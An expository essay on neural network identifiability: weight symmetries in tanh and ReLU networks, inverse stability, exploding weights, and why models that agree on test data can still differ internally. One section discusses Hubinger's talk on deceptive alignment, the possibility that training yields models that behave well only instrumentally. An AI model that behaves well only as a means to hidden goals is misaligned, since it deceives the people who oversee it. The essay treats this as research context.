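Random weights have zero probability of making a tanh network reducible, because that requires an exact zero or an exact match, but they have a positive probability of producing dead ReLU units. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only numbers that are zero or more, so it is dead for every input if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. With two incoming weights and random signs, the chance of this is 1 in 8. With a hundred incoming weights it is negligible, although units can also die in other ways. So for deep ReLU networks, it is not true that the function determines almost every weight setting up to reordering and rescaling.

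Training doesn't pick weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may favour reducible settings because they are economical, even where a random draw has zero probability of producing them.

### When the listed symmetries are the only ones

Héctor Sussmann gave the first proof of completeness in 1992, showing that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if one is a reordered and sign-flipped copy of the other. If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other leaves a sum of tanh curves and a constant, and the total is zero for every input. Tanh curves whose b and c differ by more than a joint change of sign can't cancel, because none of them is a weighted sum of the others and a constant. Every unit in one network must therefore have a matching unit in the other.

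Charles Fefferman soon extended the result to networks with several hidden layers. According to the summary in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023), the function a tanh network computes determines even its architecture, provided the weights meet a few conditions, as nearly all weights do.

The results for ReLU networks are weaker. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) considers architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before. For each such architecture, the paper constructs a particular network. If another network of that architecture meets a technical condition and computes the same function on an open region (one that includes some space around each of its points), it must be a reordered and rescaled copy of the constructed network.

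This theorem guarantees only that each eligible architecture has at least one such network. Other networks of the same architecture may have extra equivalents, for instance because they contain dead units. One network is enough for Phuong and Lampert's purpose, which was to find the transformations that preserve the function of every network. Any such transformation must also preserve the function of the network they constructed, so it can only reorder and rescale.

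Bona-Pellissier and colleagues instead give conditions that one can check for a particular network. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink marks where some unit switches on or off. Roughly, the conditions are:

- Within a hidden layer, no unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of the other units' incoming weights. This forces each hidden layer to be no wider than the layer before it.
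- Every hidden unit switches on or off somewhere inside the region of inputs.
- Every such switch affects the output.
- Kinks from later layers never join up to form a complete straight cut through the region.

If two networks of the same architecture meet these conditions and agree throughout the region, they are reordered and rescaled copies of each other, so they also agree on all inputs outside the region.

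The proof recovers the weights one layer at a time. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight cut through the whole input space. Cuts from later layers bend or stop, so the last condition makes the first layer's cuts recognisable. The position of a cut gives the unit's incoming weights and bias up to a common scaling factor. Once the first layer is known, the same argument applies to the next layer.

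Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also show what can go wrong without each condition. Consider this network with two hidden layers of one unit each:

max(0, max(0, x + a) − 1 − a)

The network computes max(0, x − 1) for every positive a. The first unit switches on at x = −a, but the second unit is still off there, so the output has no kink at that point. The biases for a = 1 and a = 100 differ by 99, and no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other.

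In another example, a network with two inputs, x and y, adds up the outputs of three ReLU units whose arguments are 2y, x − y and −x − y. Negating all three arguments leaves the network's output unchanged. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the change in output is the sum of the three arguments, which is zero. This example requires the arguments to sum to exactly zero, whereas the hidden kink example still works after small changes to all the weights.

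The conditions are quite restrictive. The width requirement rules out even a network with one input and two hidden units. The region must also contain a nonempty open set of inputs, so agreement on a finite test set is never enough.

### Is the match "pretty close" to one-to-one?

These theorems let us test a remark by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk about whether training will produce models that behave well only as a means to some other goal. Asked whether "model space" referred to what models do or to their literal parameters, Hubinger replied that there is "not quite a one to one mapping", because several implementations can compute the same function, but that "it's pretty close". He meant the function over all inputs. In his view, models that agree only on their training data can differ elsewhere.

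The remark is badly wrong as a count of weight settings, since a thousand tanh units have some 10²⁸⁶⁸ equivalent settings and a ReLU unit has infinitely many. It is more accurate as a claim about how much freedom a function leaves in the weights. A ReLU network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and one output has 102,001 weights, and rescaling gives 1,000 independent directions, or about 1%, in which they can move without changing the function. For the attention layer above, the figure was 4%. Where the identifiability theorems apply, the function fixes everything except the order of the parts and some arbitrary choices of sign, scale or coordinates, so "pretty close" is a fair description.

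Redundant units weaken this reading. If 500 of the 1,000 hidden units have an outgoing weight of zero, their 50,500 incoming weights and biases, about half the network's parameters, can take any values without changing the function. Trained networks may be closer to this case than to the ideal one. In the teacher experiment of Matveev and colleagues, units beyond the teacher's width added few important directions, which suggests that these units were nearly redundant.

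Hubinger also argues in the same talk that training favours simple models. If a simple function is one that needs few units, training tends to find the functions with the most equivalent settings of the weights, and his remark is probably least accurate for those functions. This hardly affects the talk's argument, which mainly requires that weights determine behaviour on all inputs, and they do. It matters more to anyone who wants to infer the weights from the behaviour.

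### Comparing weights after alignment

Symmetries make the ordinary weight distance misleading, so the obvious fix is to remove them before comparing models. The aligned weight distance is the smallest distance achievable by reordering, rescaling or flipping the signs of one model's units to match the other's. For example, three tanh units have 48 equivalent weight settings, and the aligned distance between any two of them is zero.

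If we compare two models by holding one fixed and rescaling the other, the smallest distance between their weights depends on how the fixed model is scaled. Take the functions 6·max(0, x) and 6.2·max(0, x), and hold the first model fixed. If its weights are (2, 3), the smallest distance is about 0.055, but if they are (200, 0.03), it is about 0.001. One way to avoid this is to standardise both models first. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues do so in their proof by rescaling every hidden unit until its incoming weights have length 1. In our example, this gives weights of (1, 6) and (1, 6.2), which are 0.2 apart.

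For networks with one hidden layer, the best pairing of units can be found without trying every order, of which there are about 4×10²⁵⁶⁷ for a thousand units. If distance is the sum of squared differences, the amount each pair adds doesn't depend on how the other units are paired. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, can then find the best pairing of n units in roughly n³ steps, or about a billion steps for a thousand units. With several hidden layers the problem is harder, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next.

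Tran and colleagues use the same algorithm to pair up attention heads, then search for the best invertible matrices by gradient descent, a method of repeated small improvements. With rotary encoding, the search for queries and keys splits into a small separate problem for each pair of entries. They tested the pairing on layers with four heads, few enough to try all 24 orders. The chosen order ranked between about second and fifth on average, measured by the loss of averages of the two aligned models. They say there is generally no principled way to certify that an alignment is the best one. A large distance after alignment may therefore mean only that the search missed a better alignment, though a small distance does show that the two models are close.

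A canonical form avoids the search. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) suggests picking one standard member from each class of equivalent weights. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that does this for tanh networks with one hidden layer. It merges or zeroes out redundant units, flips signs until the incoming weights are positive, then sorts the units by incoming weight. Two networks compute the same function if and only if their canonical forms are identical. Sorting takes little compute, about 10,000 comparisons for a thousand units.

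Sorting doesn't guarantee that models with similar weights have similar canonical forms, which is also a requirement in the notebook. For example, 5·tanh(2.01x) − 3·tanh(2x) and 5·tanh(1.99x) − 3·tanh(2x) differ in only one weight, by 0.02. But the unit with outgoing weight 5 comes first in one sorted list and second in the other, so the outgoing weights in each position differ by 8. Sorted forms are therefore good for testing whether two functions are identical, but they don't reliably measure how far apart two models are.

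The algorithm also misses units that are nearly redundant. It merges two units with incoming weights of exactly 2, but not units with weights of 2 and 2.000001, although their contributions are almost indistinguishable. Farrugia-Roberts notes that it is computationally intractable to measure precisely how close a network is to a reducible one and merge units accordingly.

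## When predictions converge but weights do not

Two networks of the same architecture can give almost identical outputs even when all weights that compute the second network's function are far from the first network's weights. Symmetries can't explain this distance, because they only map weights to others that compute the same function. A weaker result holds if the weights stay bounded. In that case, as the predictions converge, the weights approach the set of all weights that compute the limiting function.

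### A fair version of the converse

The property to test is inverse stability, introduced at the start. In symbols, for every setting θ in a given set and every function g that the set can produce, the set must contain some θ′ with

f(θ′) = g and ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ s · d(g, f(θ))^α

Here d is the chosen distance between functions, and s and α are fixed positive constants. Symmetries alone can't make a set fail this test, since θ′ can be any weights in the set that compute g.

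The other setting, θ, stays fixed. If both models could be rewritten, the distance would be meaningless for ReLU networks. For example, 6·max(0, x) and 600·max(0, x) are very different functions, but the weights (0.000006, 1,000,000) give the first and (0.0006, 1,000,000) give the second. These settings are less than 0.0006 apart, and larger outgoing weights would bring them even closer.

### Small outputs with steep slopes

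Petersen and colleagues prove that inverse stability fails under the uniform distance for essentially every network in use. Their theorem applies to networks with a Lipschitz activation function that is not a straight line, at least three units in the first hidden layer, and a bounded input region with some interior. Under these conditions, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs converge uniformly to zero, while every sequence of weights that produces those outputs grows without bound. All-zero weights produce the zero function, but none of these weight sequences approaches them.

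The construction is easy to picture with three ReLU units. The function

T(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

is a tent. It rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is zero everywhere else. Now squeeze it sideways by a factor of n² and shrink its height by a factor of n, which gives T(n²x)/n. For n = 100, the tent is 0.01 high and 0.0002 wide, and its sides have a slope of 100. As n grows, the height goes to zero but the slope goes to infinity.

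A network needs large weights to compute a function with steep slopes. In a network with L layers and a Lipschitz activation function, the slope can't exceed a constant times the Lth power of the largest connection weight. So if the slopes in a sequence of functions grow without bound, the weights do too, even if we can choose among all the weight settings that compute each function.

Berner and colleagues adapt this into an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and only two hidden units without biases:

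g(x) = k·max(0, k·x₁) − k·max(0, k·x₁ − x₂/k²)

With k = 10, this is 10·max(0, 10x₁) − 10·max(0, 10x₁ − x₂/100). The output never exceeds 0.1 in size on the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. It is 0 where both units are off. Where both are on, the large terms cancel and leave x₂/10. Only one unit is on in the thin strip between these regions. Along the square's top edge, where x₂ = 1, the output climbs from 0 to 0.1 across this strip as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.001, a slope of 100.

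If no weight exceeds w in size, two hidden units can produce a slope of at most 2w², so a slope of 100 needs a weight of at least √50, or about 7. A lemma in the same paper raises this bound to 10. It applies because the incoming weights of the two units, (10, 0) and (10, −0.01), aren't multiples of each other, and it implies that every setting of this architecture that computes g is a reordered and rescaled copy of the original. Rescaling keeps the product of a unit's outgoing weight and its weight from x₁ at 100 in size, so one of these weights must be at least 10 in size. For general k, the output is within 1/k of zero but the weights are at least k away from the all-zero setting.

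The strip covers about one four-thousandth of the square, and even inputs inside it give outputs close to zero. The two models therefore look nearly identical if we compare only their outputs. They differ in sensitivity, because moving x₁ by 0.001 can change one model's output by 0.1 but never changes the other's.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, large slopes or large outputs are the only things that can force the weights to be large. Jentzen and Kröger (2022), in *On bounds for norms of reparameterized ReLU artificial neural network parameters*, prove that each such network has an equivalent setting θ with

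‖θ‖ ≤ c·(√M + M)

where M is the steepest slope plus the size of the output at one chosen input, and c depends only on the architecture and the region of inputs. Both terms are necessary. A unit with slope 0.0001 needs a weight of at least 0.01, which is the square root, while a network that outputs a constant 6 on every input may need an output bias of 6. The paper also shows that no bound of this form holds if we replace slopes with a weaker measure of how fast a function varies.

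### Matching slopes as well as outputs

These counterexamples are a reason to compare slopes instead of outputs. The slope gap between two functions is the largest difference between their matching partial derivatives, over all inputs where both derivatives exist. In the example with k = 10, the slope gap between g and the zero function is 100, so g is not close to zero by this measure. Networks without biases all output 0 when the input is 0, so a small slope gap between two such networks also guarantees a small uniform distance on a bounded region.

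Berner and colleagues found several ways inverse stability can still fail under this stricter measure, all in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases.

**Unbalanced weights.** A single hidden unit with incoming weights (5, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0 computes the zero function. The function 0.001·max(0, x₂) has a slope gap of only 0.001 from zero, but any unit that computes it must ignore x₁, so its incoming weights are (0, a) for some a, and the weight of 5 has to change to 0. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller positive number wouldn't change this. The same problem can occur when the outgoing weight isn't zero. With incoming weights (100, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.0001, the unit computes 0.01·max(0, x₁). The function 0.01·max(0, x₂) has a slope gap of 0.01 from this, but any unit that computes it has weights at least 100 away.

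If two units both have incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1, together they compute 2·max(0, x₁), so one of them is redundant. To add 0.001·max(0, x₂) to this function, the network must change one of the units to respond only to x₂, which moves a weight by at least 1.

Units with opposite incoming weights can also cancel. Take three units with incoming weights (1, −½), (−1, −½) and (0, 1) and outgoing weight 1, and three more with the negatives of those incoming weights and outgoing weight −1. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z and the first three vectors add up to zero, the network outputs zero for every input. Unlike in the single-unit example above, all the weights have a similar size, and no two incoming weight vectors point in the same direction. But none of these vectors lies along the x₁ axis, so adding even a tiny multiple of max(0, x₁) to the output requires changing some weight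 by at least ½.

Opposite-facing units can also leave two networks with similar functions but distant weights, even when neither network contains an opposite pair itself. Berner and colleagues construct two networks with three units each, where every unit in one faces the opposite way to a unit in the other. The two functions differ only by 3x₃, where x₃ is the third input, so the slope gap is 3. The distance between the weights is at least k, which can be as large as we like.

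The unbalanced and redundant cases closely resemble the redundant units in the previous section, so they are hard to dismiss as curiosities. If training produces many such units, a trained network is a poor starting point for finding nearby weights.

#### A positive theorem for one hidden layer

Berner and colleagues then prove inverse stability for a class of networks that excludes all of these cases. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, and they must satisfy three conditions:

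- Each unit is balanced, meaning that its largest incoming weight and its largest outgoing weight have the same size.
- No two units have incoming weights that point in the same direction.
- The last two incoming weights of every unit are positive, which rules out opposite directions both within a network and between two networks.

For any setting θ in this class and any function g that the class can produce, there are weights in the class that compute g and lie within

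4·√(slope gap)

of θ. A slope gap of 0.0001 guarantees weights within 0.04. The constants don't depend on the number of inputs or hidden units. The square root comes from balancing, since a balanced unit with slope 0.0001 has weights of 0.01, so adding or removing such a unit moves weights by 0.01.

The proof uses the kinks where hidden units switch on. At each kink, the network's slope jumps by the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose the slopes of two networks differ by at most r. If a unit in one network switches on where the other network has no kink, the jump is at most 2r, because the slopes agree to within r on both sides of the boundary. Every unit with a larger product must therefore have a partner in the other network with exactly the same boundary and a product within 2r of its own. We can pair these units and rescale them to match. The unpaired units have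 products of at most 2r, so their balanced weights are small.

This argument also shows that the theorem assumes a lot. With a slope gap of 0.0001, every unit whose product exceeds 0.0002 must switch on in exactly the same place in both networks. Changing a unit from max(0, x₁ + x₂) to max(0, x₁ + 1.001·x₂) changes the output by at most 0.001 on the square. But in the thin region where only one version is on, the slopes differ by about 1, and the theorem then guarantees only that some weights lie within about 4. Two separately trained networks would almost never have their kinks in exactly the same places, so the result is more informative about networks that share their incoming weights and differ only in the last layer.

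The conditions on balance and direction don't limit which functions the networks can compute, because one can rescale any unit and merge units whose incoming weight vectors point in the same direction. The positivity condition does exclude functions. Berner and colleagues address this by adding two constant inputs, 1 and −1, and one extra hidden unit. A bias of 3 then becomes 4·1 + 1·(−1), with both weights positive, and every network with biases and one hidden layer has a counterpart in the class. But the slope gap now has to be small for all values of the two extra inputs, including values that never occur. For example, a bias of 3 could also be written as 5·1 + 2·(−1), which gives the same output on every actual input but different slopes with respect to the extra inputs.

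Berner and colleagues were interested in training, which can settle at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. Without inverse stability, a small change to the function might still reduce it. In their example, a single unit has incoming weights (−1, 0) and outgoing weight 0. It should output 0 at an input close to the x₂ axis and 1 at an input close to the positive x₁ axis. The unit is off at the second input and stays off as long as every weight moves by less than ½, so no such change reduces the error. Yet the function 0.001·max(0, x₁ − x₂) is very close to zero and has a lower error. Inverse stability rules this out in the restricted class: if no weight change smaller than r reduces the error, then no function in the class within a slope gap of r²/16 reduces it either.

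The proof doesn't carry over to deep networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero on half of its input space, so each layer may discard information that the next layer would need, giving inverse stability more ways to fail. In 2023, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues still described stability for deep ReLU networks as mostly unexplored, with only a few results for special cases such as networks without activation functions.

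Work on exact recovery has progressed further. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every deep ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of weight settings that the network's function determines up to rescaling and reordering of units. Their theorem removes the requirement in earlier theorems that layers never get wider. It applies only when two functions agree exactly, and gives no bound on how much the weights can differ when the functions are merely close.

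### What bounded weights guarantee

Suppose the weight settings θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … all lie in a closed, bounded set K, such as the settings in which no weight exceeds 100 in absolute value. Suppose also that the functions they compute converge uniformly to f. Then the distance from θₙ to the set of weight settings in K that compute f goes to zero.

The argument is by contradiction.

1. If the claim were false, infinitely many of the θₙ would stay at least some distance ε away from every setting in K that computes f.
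2. Because K is closed and bounded, some of these settings would form a sequence that converges to a point θ* in K.
3. The realisation map is continuous, so their functions would converge to f(θ*). But their functions also converge to f, so θ* computes f.
4. The settings in the sequence come closer than ε to θ*, which contradicts the first step.

The argument works for any continuous activation function and any depth. It also shows that the architecture can compute f. Petersen and colleagues use the same fact in another form: the functions that come from bounded weights form a compact set, so every sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a function in the set.

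The guarantee applies to the whole set of weights that compute f, not to any particular member. For example, let the nth model of the unbalanced unit have incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 1/n, so that it computes max(0, x₂)/n. As n grows, the functions converge to zero, and the weights converge to incoming weights (0, 1) with outgoing weight 0, which compute zero. But incoming weights (5, 0) with outgoing weight 0 also compute zero, and the models never come within 5 of that setting. Inverse stability requires nearby weights for every member of the set, so it fails here even though all the weights are bounded.

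The argument also doesn't establish how quickly the weights approach a setting that computes the same function as the outputs converge. Consider a network of ten layers with one unit each and no biases, in which every weight is 0.1. For an input x between 0 and 1, the output is 0.1¹⁰·x, which is at most one ten-billionth. The output is exactly zero on all these inputs only if at least one weight is zero or below, so the nearest setting that computes the zero function is 0.1 away. In a two-layer network with equal weights, the same output gap would put the weights within 0.00001 of such a setting. A tiny gap between outputs can therefore be much weaker evidence about the weights of a deep network than of a shallow one.

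With Jentzen and Kröger's bound, the argument covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer even if their original weights grow without limit. If the functions converge uniformly and their slopes stay below a fixed value, we can rewrite the networks so that their weights stay bounded and their functions don't change. The rewritten weights then approach the set of weights that produce the limit function. For example, we can rewrite (2n, 3/n) as (2, 3) for every n.

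#### A rate for deep tanh networks

A stronger result holds for deep tanh networks. In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) call a setting of the weights regular if no layer has any of the four kinds of redundancy listed earlier for tanh units. Nearly all settings are regular. Grohs and Trödler prove that a setting is regular exactly when moving the weights in any direction changes the function to first order, so that no direction has a zero eigenvalue in the earlier sense of stiff and sloppy directions. Near a regular setting, the distance between two sets of weights is therefore at most a constant times the gap between their outputs.

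Compactness extends this from small neighbourhoods to any closed, bounded set of regular settings. Some pairs in the set may remain at least r apart even after reordering and sign flips. If their output gaps could be arbitrarily small, a limiting pair would compute the same function without being copies of each other, which the identifiability theorems for tanh networks rule out. So the output gaps of these pairs have a positive minimum. If the set includes all reordered and sign-flipped copies of its members, the realisation map is therefore inverse stable on it under the ordinary uniform distance, with α = 1 instead of ½. For a network with P weights, measuring the output gap at almost any choice of 2P + 1 inputs is enough.

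The theorem doesn't conflict with the result of Petersen and colleagues, because their counterexamples use weights that grow without bound. But the theorem gives no explicit value for its constant, which can be very large near redundant settings. For example, 0.001·tanh(x) and 0.001·tanh(2x) both have regular weights. Their outputs differ by at most about 0.0003, but their incoming weights differ by 1, so the constant for any set that contains both must be over 3,000. If both outgoing weights were 0.000001, the constant would have to be over three million.

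The proof can't apply to ReLU networks as it stands, because rescaling can always move their weights in some directions without changing the function. Grohs and Trödler describe a general framework that could also cover smooth activation functions such as GELU, which resembles ReLU, but for each one someone would first have to prove results like those for tanh about which weights compute the same function.

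### Limits that no network of the given size can represent

So far the limit has been a function that the architecture can compute. A sequence of networks can also converge to a function that no weights in that architecture can produce, so the models have no weights to approach.

Consider a step function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Two ReLU units can imitate it with a ramp:

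max(0, k·x) − max(0, k·x − 1)

The ramp rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/k and stays at 1 afterwards. If inputs between −1 and 1 are equally likely, its root-mean-square distance from the step is about 0.04 for k = 100 and 0.004 for k = 10,000. The distance goes to zero as k grows, but no network with a continuous activation function can compute the step itself, because its output has no jumps.

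In the uniform distance, the ramps don't converge to the step at all. Just to the right of zero, the ramp is still close to 0 when the step is already 1, so the largest gap is always 1. Whether the limit can fall outside the set of functions that an architecture computes therefore depends on how we measure distance. Mathematicians call a set closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Petersen and colleagues work out which function sets are closed for the ten common activation functions on their list, in architectures whose last hidden layer has at least two units:

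| Activation function | Average distance | Uniform distance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and parametric ReLU, one hidden layer | not closed | closed |
| ReLU and parametric ReLU, more hidden layers | not closed | unknown, conjectured closed |
| The other eight, including tanh and sigmoid | not closed | not closed |

A single tanh unit shows why the last row differs. The function n·tanh(x/n) approaches x as n grows. On inputs between −1 and 1, the largest gap is about 0.003 for n = 10 and 0.00003 for n = 100. But no tanh network of any size computes x exactly on that interval. Functions this smooth that agree on an interval must agree everywhere, but the network's output is bounded over all real numbers and x isn't.

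Whenever the limit lies outside the set, the weights must grow without bound. If they stayed bounded, the compactness argument would give a setting θ* that computes the limit, but no such setting exists. In the tanh example, the outgoing weight is n, and any other choice of weights for these functions must also grow without bound as n increases. The slopes of n·tanh(x/n) never exceed 1, so tanh networks, unlike ReLU networks with one hidden layer, can have weights that grow without bound without any steep slopes.

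Weights can explode even when the function set is closed. The steep functions of Berner and colleagues come from ReLU networks with one hidden layer, whose function set is closed under the uniform distance. These functions converge to zero, which the architecture can compute, but the networks' weights grow without bound.

### Exploding weights as data grow

Petersen and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in the data limit described at the start, where a network of fixed size learns from more and more examples and its error approaches the lowest the architecture can reach. Suppose the function that gives the average label for each input has no best approximation in the architecture, meaning that for every network, another with the same architecture has a smaller root-mean-square distance to the function. Then, as the number of examples goes to infinity, the probability that the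 largest weight exceeds any given number approaches 1.

As a network learns the step function from more examples, its predictions steadily improve, but its weights keep growing. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1, labelled 0 if negative and 1 if positive. With 10,000 examples, the nearest one on either side of zero is typically about 0.0002 away. To fit every example exactly, the network's output must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 0.0004, a slope of about 2,500. The slope of a network with two ReLU units is at most twice the square of its largest weight, so that weight must be at least about 35. With a million examples, the slope is about 250,000 and the largest weight must be at least about 350.

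Large weights aren't necessary when the labels change gradually with the inputs. Jentzen and Kröger consider a ReLU network with one input and five hidden units, trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and labels between −1 and 1. If any two labels differ by no more than their inputs do, then some network with the lowest possible squared error has no weight larger than 56, however many examples there are. Training may still find an equivalent network with much larger weights.

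The result of Petersen and colleagues applies only to networks that get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error. Many training methods penalise large weights and so don't reach it. In the step example, keeping the weights small adds little error. Two units with weights no larger than 10 can produce the ramp with slope 100, which is within about 0.04 of the step on average. Reducing that difference to 0.004 takes weights of 100.

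## What agreement on data shows about the inside of a model

The results so far compare functions over a whole region of inputs, but in practice we can only observe that two models agree on a sample. We want to know what that agreement implies about their outputs on other inputs and about their internal workings.

### What a sample supports

Suppose two classifiers give the same answers on 3,000 inputs drawn independently from some source. If they disagreed on a fraction p of all inputs from that source, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.001. So we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.1% of such inputs. More generally, if two classifiers agree on all n inputs, the 95% upper bound on their rate of disagreement is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

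A disagreement rate of 0.1% still allows a thousand different answers in a million. We would need about three million agreements to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The rule also tells us nothing about inputs drawn in any other way. The functions x and |x| agree on every positive number, so no amount of positive data can separate them, but they disagree on every negative number. A ReLU network with two hidden units can compute either one:

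x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The two networks differ in one outgoing weight, which is −1 in the first and 1 in the second. The unit max(0, −x) outputs 0 on positive inputs, so this weight has no effect on the error there. Training that only reduces the error therefore leaves the weight at the initial value set by the random seed. As a result, two training runs can produce networks that fit the data perfectly but give different outputs on negative inputs.

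Smooth networks that agree on data have less freedom to differ elsewhere. Under the conditions of Grohs and Trödler's theorem, two deep tanh networks with P weights compute the same function if they agree exactly at 2P + 1 inputs. For a model with a billion weights, applying this result would take about two billion inputs and outputs, all known to unlimited precision. Matching labels on a test set are much weaker evidence that two models compute the same function.

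### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the best-known demonstration with a language model in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, which Google had released the year before, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a final classifier and the order of the training examples.

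On new examples from the same dataset, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels, they would have agreed about 72% of the time. So the copies had learned much the same thing about ordinary examples.

McCoy and his co-authors then tested the copies on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs for which common shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets every such pair wrong. The copies' accuracy on pairs of this type ranged from 0% to 66.2% (guessing would give 50%). Most of the variation between copies came from these pairs, and the copies were reasonably consistent on the other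 five main categories in HANS.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Underspecification is harmful when those models behave differently on the inputs that matter in deployment.

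One of their examples is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data determine only this difference. The difference is 0.2 when β = 1.2 and D = 1, and also when β = 0.25 and D = 20. Yet by the standard formula for this model, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second. No symmetry connects these two settings, which give different functions that happen to agree on the early data.

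D'Amour and his colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ImageNet test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the original test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

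Some of that increase is expected, because the copies classified only 26% of ObjectNet images correctly and so had far more errors to disagree about. A better test is whether some copies were consistently more accurate than others. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell on the copies at random. The observed spread would be rare by chance on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.2). Accuracy on ImageNet was also only weakly related to accuracy on ObjectNet, so choosing the copy with the best ImageNet score would have done little to improve accuracy on ObjectNet. Copies of a larger classifier with much more pretraining did better, but they still disagreed on 6% of ImageNet images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

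A later paper, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), helps separate real differences between runs from noise. It fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated figure for the whole distribution of inputs was 0.21 points, so most of the apparent variation came from the limited number of test examples. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so those runs did differ. The range from 0% to 66% on HANS is much too wide to be sampling noise.

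D'Amour's group reproduced the instability on HANS and found that it also depends on the random seed used in pretraining. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that, among McCoy's 100 copies, those that handled word order fairly well and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins. Basins are regions of weights with low error, separated by regions with higher error. In this case, comparing weights could have revealed a difference that the ordinary test scores missed.

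Models can also agree more on some parts of ordinary data than on others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average KL divergence between the predictions of language models trained from different seeds. After a brief initial phase, the predictions converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones. An average over ordinary text therefore gives most weight to the words on which such models agree best.

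### What exactly equal predictions determine

A model uses its weights to turn each input into representations, which are vectors of internal activity, and then turns these into predictions. If two models make exactly the same predictions, those predictions determine almost everything about the last representation before the output.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that turn an input x into a vector h(x), called its embedding, and assign each possible answer y a vector g(y), called its unembedding. The score of an answer is the inner product h(x)·g(y), which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

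p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all answers y′. For example, if h(x) is (1, 2), g(yes) is (3, 0) and g(no) is (0, 1), the scores are 3 and 2, so the probability of "yes" is about 0.73. Many image classifiers and standard language models have this form. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token.

We can multiply a model's embeddings by any invertible matrix without changing its predictions if we adjust the unembeddings to cancel it, as with the queries and keys of an attention layer. The linear identifiability theorem, which Nielsen's group take from earlier work, shows that if two models have embeddings with M entries and give the same probabilities for all inputs and answers, their embeddings and unembeddings can differ essentially only in this way.

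1. Pick a reference answer y₀. Because the denominator cancels, log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) equals h(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Choose M other answers for which the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This gives M equations, which together determine h(x) from the log-probabilities.
3. The other model has the same log-probabilities, so its embedding h′(x) satisfies equations with the same values. Solving them gives h(x) = A·h′(x), with a single matrix A that works for every input.

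The proof assumes a diversity condition, meaning that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span all M dimensions. With only two possible answers and M = 2, the condition fails because there is only one difference vector, and the part of h(x) at right angles to it can be anything without affecting the predictions. Language models don't have this shortage of answers. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while its embeddings have at most a few thousand entries.

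The theorem applies regardless of how the two models compute their embeddings, so the models can have different architectures as long as they share the same set of answers and the same M. But it covers only the last representation, and researchers have yet to prove a comparable result for earlier layers.

### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, so a useful result has to cover models whose probabilities are only close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar embeddings. They construct pairs of models whose divergence goes to zero while their embeddings stay fixed and no linear map connects one model's embeddings to the other's.

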